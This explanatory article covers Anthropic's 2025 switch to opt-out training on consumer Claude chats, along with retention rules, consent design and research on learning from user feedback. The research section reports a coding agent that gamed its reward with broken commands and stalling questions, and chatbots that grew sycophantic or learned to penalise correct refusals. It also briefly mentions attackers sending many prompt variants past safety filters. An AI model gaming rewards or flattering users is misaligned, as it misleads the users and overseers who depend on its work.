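# Anthropic's 2025 change of policy on training Claude with consumer chats

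## What had Anthropic said about training on users' conversations before August 2025?

Until 28 August 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, had told the public that it did not train its generative models (the models that write text) on users' conversations without their explicit permission. That day it announced new terms for people who use Claude on a personal account. The terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions in the programming tool Claude Code. *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that existing users would see a pop-up about the use of their chats for training and could refuse there. If users allow the training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years, according to its log of revisions, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

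### What a company can do with a conversation

A chatbot like Claude runs on its maker's servers, so the company receives every message a user types. It usually stores the exchange so that the user can return to it. It also scans the text for abuse, which Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described as typical of the industry. The company can also train models on the exchange, but it doesn't need to do so to answer the user. In its legal documents, Anthropic calls what a user sends, including typed text, uploaded files and photos, "Inputs" and Claude's answers "Outputs". In 2023 it used "Prompts" instead of "Inputs".

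Training means using data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) described two steps. During pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text, cut into short chunks called tokens, until it can predict how a text is likely to continue. During post-training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, human reviewers judge them for things like accuracy and safety, and the company uses those judgements to steer the model. The company also gives the model examples of good answers. Real conversations could be used in either step, but they are probably most useful in post-training, since a user who corrects Claude or marks a reply as bad is doing roughly what a paid reviewer does.

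Training is also harder to undo than storage. A company can delete a stored chat, but once the chat has helped to set a model's parameters, there is no file to remove. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective 19 February, Anthropic warned that acting on requests about its training dataset was complex and that users' rights there were limited. The default therefore matters a great deal for people who never open their settings. A company uses their data under an opt-out system, which requires users to refuse, but not under an opt-in system, which requires users to give permission.

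Data protection law distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic is the controller when someone talks to Claude on a personal account. When an employer gives its staff Claude for Work accounts, or a firm builds an app on Claude, that business is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. The privacy policy does not apply to data that Anthropic handles as a processor. Business customers have a separate contract, the Commercial Terms.

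### From "usually" to "unless"

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2023), in force from 8 July of that year, listed Prompts and Outputs among the data the company used "To de-identify it and train our AI models". (De-identifying a text means removing its link to the person it came from.) The legal grounds it gave were consent, contract and "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that does not require the person's agreement. The policy said that Anthropic "usually" used data in this way only with the user's authorisation, which allowed for exceptions. Anthropic would also do so "without reference to you" to train classifiers for its trust and safety work, which are models that sort texts into categories such as harmful and harmless.

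Because of the word "usually," a careful reader in 2023 could not have told from this document alone whether Anthropic might train Claude on an ordinary chat.

In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), effective 4 March, Anthropic promised, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models, unless" one of three conditions was met: its safety systems had flagged the conversation for review, the user had reported the material to the company (for instance, through the feedback buttons), or the user had explicitly opted in to training.

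Anthropic had probably adopted the rule somewhat earlier. In *Data input controls and audit*, an undated document describing its practices to the UK government, the company already listed feedback and explicit opt-in as ways for data to enter training. It also cited Section 5 of its privacy policy, "Rights and Choices". That heading is Section 5 in the July 2023 policy but Section 4 in the March 2024 one, so the document most likely predates March 2024.

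When Anthropic added the new clause, it kept the table row about de-identifying data and training models. The row still listed Inputs and Outputs, but now gave legitimate interests as the only ground. It was still in Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) of 5 June. On a strict reading, the clause takes precedence because it limits what the company may do, while the row only names kinds of data. But someone who read only the table would have got the impression that Anthropic trained models on Inputs and Outputs.

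Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) of 17 December fixed this by giving research "excluding model training" and research "including model training" separate rows in the table. In the February 2025 version, the model-training row listed two items, feedback and the Inputs and Outputs that the safety systems had flagged. Anthropic described the December edits to the table in its revision log as "non-substantive clarifications" of what it was already doing. If that is right, the older table had overstated the company's use of chats for about nine months. The substance of the clause itself did not change in any of these revisions.

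### The three exceptions in practice

Suppose a user asks Claude how to write ransomware that will spread through a company's network. Anthropic's automated systems look for such requests in real time. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the March 2024 model card (a technical description published with a release), explains that Claude is then told to respond more cautiously, and that in severe cases Anthropic blocks the response. Afterwards Anthropic could train on the conversation without asking the user, but its policy allowed this only for detecting misuse and enforcing the usage rules, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". Anthropic also said it would first separate the text from the user's ID, though it could restore the link to act against the person responsible.

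Anthropic said it trained "internal generative models" as well as classifiers on flagged material. Axios reported the company's position that flagged prompts could be used to improve its abuse detection but not "the models themselves". The two accounts agree only if "the models themselves" means the Claude models that the public uses.

Feedback was a more ordinary way for conversations to enter training. If a user clicked the thumbs-down icon because Claude got a tax rule wrong, Anthropic stored the related conversation. From December 2024 its policy specified the "entire" conversation, which would include a payslip the user had pasted in ten messages earlier. In March and June 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would train on this material when users submitted feedback "and provide us permission". By December it had removed those last words, and in the February 2025 table it treated submitting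 feedback as consent. According to Axios, a dialog box told users about this when they gave feedback. Anthropic had a stricter rule for Claude Code. In *Data usage*, before the new terms, it committed not to train generative models on feedback from that tool.

The policy did not describe a mechanism for explicit opt-in. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes the best-documented one, which was for organisations. Once an administrator enrols the organisation, Anthropic receives its Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API (the interface through which developers send requests to Claude from their software) and may train models on them. The choice binds every member of the organisation, and all of them learn of it. Anthropic added the programme to its privacy policy on 1 May 2025. In June it was offering participants 30% off, so it was by then willing to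 pay something for conversations of this kind.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's most widely circulated statement on the subject came in its announcement of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Near the end, Anthropic named privacy as one of the principles guiding its development of models. It said it would not train its generative models on what users submitted "unless a user gives us explicit permission to do so". It added that, to date, it had "not used any customer or user-submitted data" to train them.

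The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted both sentences on his personal blog the same day. So did John Gruber in *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) on Daring Fireball, adding, "Even Apple can't say that." Copies of the announcement saved in 2026 lack the sentence that began "To date" and have a link at the top to the new consumer terms. The date of the edit and the reason for it are unknown.

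One of the two sentences set a rule for the future, while the other only reported on the past and did not commit Anthropic to anything. The rule was stricter than the privacy policy in force that day, which let Anthropic train internal generative models on flagged conversations. A user whose message triggers a safety filter has not given explicit permission for that training. The report on the past may still have been true, because Anthropic may not have used its right to train on those conversations, or may have been referring only to its public models.

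Anthropic's technical documents from the period support the report. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic wrote that it had not trained the models on any prompt or output data from users or customers, including free users, Pro subscribers and API customers. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* of February 2025 repeats the sentence almost word for word. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this as confirmation that the company had not trained on user data, "period".

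That is a fair description of those models, but it would overstate how strict Anthropic's rule was. The policy in force that month had three exceptions, and it did not stop the company from using them for the next model.

Anthropic did use opted-in data for the next generation of models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, lists training data from users who "have opted in" to this use. Willison quoted the passage that same month, so it is not a later insertion. Anthropic did not specify how many people this involved, which products the data came from, or whether a thumbs-down counted as opting in. It may well have, since the February policy treated feedback as consent. The Development Partner Program is less likely to have supplied most of the data, because it was added to the privacy policy only in the month of the release, but the card does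 not rule this out. The disclosure was still enough for the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), to give the company a score of 1 for disclosing how it acquires data.

The claim that Anthropic never trained on chats had always been less precise than the policy, and it was already untrue three months before the new terms.

### How long Anthropic kept conversations

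From at least June 2024, a conversation that a user deleted disappeared from their history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic kept other material much longer. The longest periods below come from the July 2024 version of its help page *How long do you store personal data*, and the company had given the UK government the same figures.

| Material | How long Anthropic kept it |
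|---|---|
| Conversations that the user deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Feedback transcripts from Claude Code | 30 days |
| Inputs and Outputs from flagged conversations | Up to 2 years |
| Sessions shared through the Development Partner Program | Up to 2 years |
| Scores that the safety classifiers assigned | 7 years |
| Feedback, bug reports and other data given with consent | 10 years |

The 30-day figure did not cover every case, as the same help page also gave a limit of 90 days from receipt or generation, which Anthropic and the customer could agree to change.

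A user who deleted a chat could expect it to be gone within a month, but if a user rated one answer in a chat, Anthropic might keep a copy of the chat for ten years. By comparison, the five-year retention period in the new terms was long for an ordinary conversation and short for feedback.

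## What changed in August 2025, and whose data does it cover?

Under the new terms, Anthropic may train its generative models on ordinary conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Previously, it could do so only if the user had opted in or given feedback, or if the conversation had been flagged for safety. Wheeler (2025) logged the revision in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, and described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

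Anthropic described the policy change differently in two documents. In its announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it said it was giving users a choice about whether to allow training. In the European version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), it reserved the right to train on Inputs and Outputs "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". The two descriptions differ only for users who make no choice, and the deadline for choosing left few people in that position.

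### The timetable

Anthropic began showing the notice to existing users on 28 August 2025. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users who accepted early came under the new terms at once. According to its revision log, Anthropic first gave the others until 28 September to choose, then extended the deadline to 8 October. The current copy of the announcement gives only the later date. Wheeler gives 25 September, which is probably a mistake, since it matches neither date in the log.

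After 8 October, users had to select a setting before they could continue using Claude. Someone who ignored the notice could not resume an old chat or start a new one. Since the new rules apply only to new or resumed chats, that person's earlier conversations should have stayed out of training.

### Which conversations count

A chat from before the change can be used for training only if the user resumes it. Anthropic's *Data policies*, part of the Claude Code documentation, rules out training on earlier chats "with no additional activity".

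When a user resumes an old chat, the earlier messages are probably covered too. *Is my data used for model training?* defines the material Anthropic may use as the entire related conversation, any content in it, the user's custom styles and preferences, and data from Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. It does not address the older part of a resumed chat separately, but "entire" most naturally includes it. A user who returns to a long conversation about a divorce to ask one more question may therefore be allowing Anthropic to train on all of it.

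Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even when the training setting is on, and it does not use deleted chats in future training. It also excludes raw content from connectors, which let Claude read from services such as Google Drive. If a user asks Claude to summarise a contract stored there, the contract is excluded unless the user copies it into the chat. Claude's summary is an Output, though, so it presumably counts as part of the conversation.

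Even if a user refuses to allow training, Anthropic may use chats flagged by its safety systems to improve its internal safety models, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research", according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. The last purpose goes beyond the earlier policy, which covered only misuse. Safety research can include many kinds of work at an AI company, and Anthropic does not define it in that document.

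Feedback remains the other exception, because Anthropic may train on a conversation the user has rated even if the user has refused training. It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the rated chat with the user's other conversations. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists a separate opt-in for people who join the Trusted Tester Program.

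Anthropic loosened its rules on feedback from programmers who use Claude Code. In its current documentation, it has dropped its promise not to train generative models on that feedback and says it may use it to improve its products and services. It also keeps feedback transcripts for five years instead of 30 days. Stricter rules apply if a user answers Claude Code's satisfaction survey and then agrees to upload the session. Anthropic keeps that transcript for up to six months and cannot train on it.

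### Five years or 30 days

If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep new and resumed conversations for up to five years because of how long it takes to develop a model. If the user refuses, the existing 30-day retention period still applies. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years in either case. The retention periods for flagged conversations and safety scores did not change.

The 30 days most likely start when the user deletes a chat, though Anthropic's wording leaves this less clear. In an October 2025 copy of *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic wrote that if users refused training, their chats would stay in its back-end storage for up to 30 days. Taken literally, this would mean that no chat lasted more than 30 days. But all consumers had been under the 30-day rule before the change, and Anthropic still expected them to have older chats to resume.

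Anthropic's later wording fits that reading. The 2026 version of *How long do you store my data?* no longer includes the sentence about people who refuse, and it applies the 30 days only to deleted chats. Anthropic also says there that it may keep the five-year data "in a de-identified format" in its "model training pipelines". The five years would then apply to a copy made for training, separate from the chat that the user sees. For Claude Code, however, Anthropic still lists a plain 30-day period for consumers who refuse.

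### Changing one's mind

The training setting, labelled "Help improve Claude", is in the privacy settings, and users can change it at any time. If a user switches it off, Anthropic stops using new conversations for training and stops including stored ones in new training runs. It does not remove data from training runs that have already begun or models it has already trained.

The start date of a training run therefore matters more than the model's release date. If Anthropic starts training a model on a user's chats in January and the user opts out in March, the chats remain part of that model's training data, even though the model may not be released until summer. On these help pages, Anthropic promises only to stop using the stored training copies in future runs when the user switches the setting off, not to erase them.

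Suppose a Pro user accepts the new terms on 1 September 2025 with the setting on. That day she reopens a chat from May. On 10 September she deletes another chat from May that she had not reopened. On 15 October she rates an answer in a third chat, and on 1 March 2026 she switches the setting off.

| Conversation | While the setting is on | From 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The May chat that she reopened | Anthropic may train on it, probably including the messages from May, and may keep a copy until about September 2030 | It stays out of new training runs but remains in runs already begun and models already trained |
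| The May chat that she deleted | It disappears from her history at once and from Anthropic's back-end storage by 10 October; it never became eligible for training | Nothing changes |
| The chat in which she rated an answer | Anthropic may train on the whole chat and keeps it until October 2030 | Anthropic may still train on it as feedback |
| A chat that she starts in April 2026 | Does not exist yet | Anthropic may not train on it unless its safety systems flag the chat or she gives feedback |

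The table covers the case where Anthropic's safety systems flagged none of these chats, and it counts the five years from the day she reopened the chat or rated the answer. If she had used the deleted chat after 1 September, Anthropic could have included it in a training run that began before she deleted it. Deleting it would then have kept it out of only later runs.

Users have the least control over chats they have rated. Changing the setting does not withdraw their feedback, and a user who clicks thumbs-down to complain about an answer may not expect that feedback to remain after she opts out of training.

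### Business accounts

Anthropic left its business customers under their existing terms. The change does not apply to Claude for Work (the Team and Enterprise plans), Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API. It also does not apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which offer models on the cloud providers' own infrastructure.

The distinction between controller and processor helps explain why the change covers personal accounts and not business ones. Anthropic is the processor of a law firm's documents, so it needs the firm's permission to train Claude on them for its own purposes. Anthropic is the controller of data from personal accounts, so it can set the purpose itself and then ask the user to accept or refuse.

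Anthropic also stated, in an earlier version of its *Service Specific Terms*, that the technology it supplied to Bedrock and Vertex gave it no access to customers' content on those platforms.

Anthropic can still train on business data with permission. In the business version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic says that it may train on chats that people report through the feedback button, and that it keeps them for five years. An employee who clicks the button can therefore share a whole conversation, including any confidential material in it. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by disabling the button for all members.

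How long Anthropic ordinarily keeps business data depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company automatically deletes API data within 30 days unless the customer has agreed to another period or one of a few exceptions applies. In products with a saved history, such as Claude for Work, it keeps conversations so that users can continue them, and erases them from its back-end systems within 30 days of deletion.

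### Claude Code depends on the account

The terms that cover a Claude Code session depend on the account used. A programmer might open the same company repository first through a personal Max account and then through the employer's Enterprise account. The consumer terms apply to the first session, and if the training setting is on, Anthropic may train on it and keep it for five years. The Commercial Terms apply to the second, and Anthropic does not train on it by default. The employer has the same interest in keeping the code private in both sessions.

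An employee who signs up for Pro with a work email address cannot assume that the company's contract protects the chats, because the European consumer terms allow Anthropic to link the account to the employer's enterprise account but do not guarantee that it will. If the accounts are linked, the employer's administrator may be able to monitor and control the employee's account.

### The Development Partner Program

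Organisations can still share their Claude Code sessions through the Development Partner Program. Unlike the consumer setting, it is a true opt-in, and Anthropic receives nothing for training through the programme until an administrator clicks "Join". Individual programmers have less say than consumers do because the administrator decides for everyone.

An organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic may still store the sessions it has already received for the full two years. Anthropic promises not to link the training data to other customer information. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Vertex cannot take part, and neither can accounts with zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Organisations that pay by invoice do not see the option in their settings and have to ask their account executive whether they are eligible.

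The contract covers more data than the help page describes. The help page excludes the Claude apps and any API calls unrelated to Claude Code. But the *Service Specific Terms* allow Anthropic to use "the data that Customer submits to the Services" for its products, including training, once the customer has enabled the programme. A cautious company lawyer would want the narrower description in the contract.

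### The privacy policies of 2026

Anthropic has revised its privacy policy twice since the change, but neither revision affected the training rules. The 12 January 2026 version added a link to a separate policy on consumer health data, for users in some US states who connect health apps to Claude, and gathered the regional disclosures into one section.

Anthropic published a longer revision on 8 June, effective 8 July. It applies to consumer accounts and adds passages on identity checks, research interviews and tasks that Claude carries out in other companies' apps. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas shows the old and new texts side by side. The central clause barely changed. Anthropic may still train on Inputs and Outputs unless the user opts out, and the exceptions for flagged chats and feedback remain.

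When Claude retrieves data from a connected service, that data now "becomes part of your Inputs". Together with the training clause, this definition would allow Anthropic to train on a user's emails or files after Claude had fetched them. PPC Land noted in *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* that some integrations may give Claude ongoing access until the user disconnects them.

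That seems to conflict with the exclusion of raw connector content, but a company can promise to do less than its policy permits. The January policy's definition of Inputs also included connected apps, in vaguer words, so the July text may only have made an existing right explicit. However, the exclusion comes from a help page, and one copy of that page from Anthropic is dated 16 March 2026, before the new definition. The policy would protect users better if it contained the exclusion.

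The *Consumer Terms of Service* did not change at the same time. A copy from mid-2026 still has an effective date of 8 October 2025.

### Thirty-day storage for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require that all prompts and answers for its most capable models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, be stored for 30 days. This rule about business data is easy to confuse with the training policy. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it would miss the pattern.

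The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, which had to give it up wherever they wanted to use these models. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. By default, the company deletes the business data after 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or must keep it by law. Its staff can read a conversation only if the systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing.

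Anthropic says it did not introduce the rule in order to train on business data, and the contract supports this. The relevant clause in the Service Specific Terms overrides promises of zero retention, but it permits only storage and "safety reviews" and does not mention training. For customers on cloud platforms, Anthropic also commits to process the data on their behalf, so it remains a processor.

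Many companies in regulated industries objected to the storage itself. On 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic announced a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but they send the alerts to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to provide the staff to handle these alerts.

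Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic later extended this option to Fable 5.2, which it added to the list of affected models on 9 November. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The rollout was still in phases, and other customers remained under the 30-day rule. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic describes the zero-retention exemption as temporary and reserves the right to withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

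## Why did Anthropic want the data, and do its reasons hold up?

Anthropic gave two main reasons for wanting consumers' conversations. In its announcement, it wrote that people who allowed training would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". In a fuller explanation, quoted by meetpateltech in *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, the company supported the first reason by arguing that real conversations show "which responses are most useful and accurate for users". Its example was a developer who debugs code with an AI model and so leaves signals that help later models with similar tasks.

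Anthropic gave separate reasons for keeping the data for five years. According to *Opt-out required*, an article on the German technology news site heise, the company said that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and argued that consistent data over long periods makes models more stable and predictable. The development time accounts for less than half of the five years. The rest makes sense only if Anthropic uses the same conversations for several generations of models, a right it reserves in its current policy on model training. In that policy, Anthropic also says it may need old data to reproduce or explain a model's behaviour.

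### How a conversation becomes a training signal

Suppose a programmer asks Claude for a function that reads dates from a spreadsheet. Claude assumes the month comes first, so the function fails on 31/12/2025, and the programmer pastes in the error message. Claude's second version runs but skips blank rows. The programmer tells Claude to keep them, then accepts the third version and saves it to the project.

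If Anthropic only added this exchange to the pre-training data, the model would learn to predict all of the text, including the faulty function. In post-training, the company can use the programmer's reactions. The error message shows that the first version failed, the correction identifies what was wrong with the second, and the acceptance suggests that the third was good. The company can then pair the first and third versions as a worse and a better answer to the same request, and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. It can also train a separate "reward model" to predict how users will react, and use its scores to train the main model on requests that no user has rated.

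Anthropic doesn't specify in its training policy which of these methods it applies to consumer chats. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has been more open about its practice. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company learns from the code suggestions that users accept and reject, with over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands on its own). *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that Cursor gives new versions to users and converts their responses into rewards.

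The gains were small. daily.dev, summarising the Composer post, reports that the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to cheat by producing broken commands, which avoided a negative reward, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off difficult edits.

Coding sessions are probably the richest data Anthropic gained. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns, and only 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into users' commits. Each deletion or correction is a possible training signal that programmers supply for free.

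### What the experiments found

Ordinary chats contain less feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% expressed no explicit view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers used another AI model to sort a larger set of reactions by satisfaction and discarded the unclear ones. That left 186,000 examples, labelled from 1 (the user rejects the answer) to 4 (the user is explicitly satisfied).

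They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that the label *y* for an answer would exceed each of the lower levels. The answer's score is the expected label:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the answer scores 2.8. Peng and colleagues used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model wrote eight answers and learned to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. The model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When it was trained with a conventional reward model, which had learned from paid annotators' comparisons, its average reached 60.4.

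This supports Anthropic's claim fairly directly, since the users were only trying to get something done. The researchers also found that reward models improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. A company therefore has reason to want a little data from each of many people, which it is more likely to get if training is on by default.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got much less encouraging results. They took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new one. For one set of new answers they gave it only the original request, and for the other they also gave it the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. If complaints are useful, models trained on the second set should score higher. The table gives the scores of the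 models trained on WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
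| Mistral, WildBench | −19.01 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved results on the short questions but hurt them on the hard ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at users' unspoken wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already clear. Training on conversations with complaints also worked no better on WildBench than training on randomly chosen ones.

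Filtering probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, because raw conversations seem to be of little use for training until someone filters them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a model rewrite its answers in response to WildChat users' follow-ups, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In a test built on real users' conversations, the model's win rate rose by 23.4 points with quality filters and by 2.5 points without them.

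Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated users. They generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" because they had found no open dataset of real people working through complex reasoning problems with a model. The evidence that real chats improve reasoning is therefore weaker than the evidence that they improve coding or instruction following. All of these academic experiments used small models, which have more to learn than Claude does, so the results make Anthropic's claim plausible but don't show how much Claude would gain.

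### Does the safety reason need the new permission?

Anthropic could already train its safety classifiers on flagged conversations without asking users, and it had told the UK government so. How much the new permission adds depends on which errors the company wants to fix.

Suppose the classifiers flag 1,000 conversations out of a million. Of these, 600 are attempted scams and 400 are harmless, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Another 200 scams go unnoticed. Reviewers can find all 400 false alarms among the flagged conversations and use them to correct the classifiers. Anthropic did not need new permission to do this, although it advertised fewer false alarms as one of the benefits.

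Nobody flagged the 200 missed scams, so the old rule kept them out of training. Ordinary chats would also help the company check that a stricter classifier doesn't start flagging new kinds of harmless requests. According to a summary of the announcement, Anthropic intended to use the data to improve its detection of harmful patterns of use. That is a legitimate use for a broader sample, but it has an obvious weakness because a scammer can switch the training setting off.

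Learning from users can also make the main model less safe. Users often react badly when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those reactions without correction learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases among their 186,000 examples. In test cases where refusing was right, the smaller version of their reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. Liu and colleagues found a related problem with praise, some of which came from users who had just got a model to break its rules.

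Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, saw the same tension in a live product. They trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions and compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Pushing the training too far produced models that ended their answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

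Anthropic's safety reason may still have been sincere. But the company offered a single switch for training classifiers and training Claude, when it could have asked for permission for each separately. It did separate the two purposes in its 2026 rule on 30-day storage. A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes the company's promise not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety.

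### The competitive explanation

When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic referred the reporter to its announcement. In *Anthropic users face a new choice*, Loizos (2025) theorized that the company needed large amounts of high-quality conversational data to compete with OpenAI and Google, and needed it more than "fuzzy feelings about its brand". heise also wrote that the decision reflected intense competition. Neither article cites internal documents or a source at the company.

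Most of the known facts fit both accounts. If real conversations improve Claude, they help both its users and its market position. Including Claude Code makes sense either way, because coding sessions are full of usable corrections and programmers are valuable customers. So does the earlier discount for organisations that shared their coding sessions. Anthropic's contracts with business customers required it to exclude them from the change, but excluding them was also good for sales, because they get models that have learned from consumers' chats without contributing their own.

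The timing is harder to explain. Real conversations would have been useful for training in 2024 too, when Anthropic promised not to use them without explicit permission, and it had the same rivals then. Loizos also connects the change to growing scrutiny of how AI companies store data, citing a court order that required OpenAI to keep even deleted chats. That order was about storage at a different company, so it does little to explain why Anthropic wanted to train on chats.

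The competitive account is probably right, though incomplete. Anthropic sells access to its models, so its wish for better ones very likely had something to do with its rivals. Its stated reasons describe what the data is good for, and the research mostly supports them, but they omit what the company stood to gain.

### What protects the people in the data?

Anthropic says it automatically separates conversations from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them. It also says it filters or obscures sensitive data with tools derived from its work on privacy-preserving analysis, and that it does not sell the conversation data to third parties or use it to build profiles of people or market things to them.

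Removing the ID does not make a conversation anonymous. If a user pastes in a cover letter, her name, employer and telephone number are in the text, and only the filter can remove them. Even if it does, a colleague may recognise her from a description of her job. In the help page that sets out these promises, Anthropic gives no error rate for the filter and does not define "sensitive".

The analysis tools it mentions don't settle the matter either. One is Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. Anthropic says Clio extracts general patterns and applies minimum thresholds to keep details from individual conversations out of the results. Training on the date function above, however, requires the actual code and correction. A filter can use Clio's methods for recognising private details, but it lacks the protection of reporting only on large groups.

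Separating chats from their owners also conflicts somewhat with letting the owners change their minds. Anthropic presumably has to keep some record of which chats are a user's until a training run begins, so that it can leave her stored chats out of new runs if she opts out.

Anthropic also removes duplicated passages and randomises certain sequences before pre-training, which can make a model less likely to repeat its training data word for word. It trains Claude not to disclose personal information it may have picked up. These measures reduce the risk that a stranger will extract someone's details from Claude, but they don't address the objection of a user who doesn't want the company to use her conversations at all.

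The promise not to sell data is clearer, but it addresses concerns about advertisers and data brokers. Anthropic can keep that promise fully and still earn money from what its models learn from the chats.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about actual use

In its training policy, Anthropic lists user data alongside public web pages, third-party datasets and data it generates internally. For ordinary chats, it refers to users who have "opted into" training, which poorly describes the new opt-out terms.

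The policy allows the company to use material from any of these sources at every stage, from pre-training to safety testing and published research.

Anthropic does not state there how many conversations it has used, how many users left the setting on, or which models were trained on their chats. The list also covers only what the company "may" use. The Claude 4 system card did name opted-in users' data as a source, but it predates the new terms. Readers cannot tell from the policy alone whether consumer chats make up a thousandth of the post-training data or most of it.

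## How did users, journalists and researchers respond, and was the choice fairly put?

Much of the criticism was about how Anthropic asked for the data, more than about the training itself. Existing users saw the new terms in a pop-up inside Claude, which Field (2025) described in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, published by The Verge on the day of the announcement. The pop-up had a large heading, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", and a big black "Accept" button. Below the button, in smaller print, Anthropic asked users to allow training on their chats and coding sessions, with the switch already on. Users could press "Not now" to postpone the decision, but only until the deadline.

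Someone who wanted to return to an unfinished chat could agree to training and five years of storage just by pressing the black button. Field expected many people to do this without reading, and Loizos repeated the concern in TechCrunch. The harshest criticism came in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*. A dark pattern is an interface that manipulates people into a choice. The site objected to the preset switch, the faint "Not now" button and the friendly phrase "You can help".

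None of these articles had figures on what users did. The nearest evidence is a survey of 211 chatbot users, only 7% of whom had opted out of training. Tao, Pan and colleagues cite it in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). The survey was not about Anthropic's pop-up, which put the switch in front of everyone, so Claude's users may well have opted out more often.

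Individual accounts suggest that the screen confused some people. One user who regularly read update notices could not remember being offered a choice, and thought a window might have vanished while they were typing. Another believed that accepting the new terms meant also accepting five-year data retention. In Claude Code, by contrast, one programmer reported getting a plain question in the terminal and having to answer it. If that account is right, Anthropic had a more neutral way of asking and used it in only one of its products.

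### Opt-in or opt-out?

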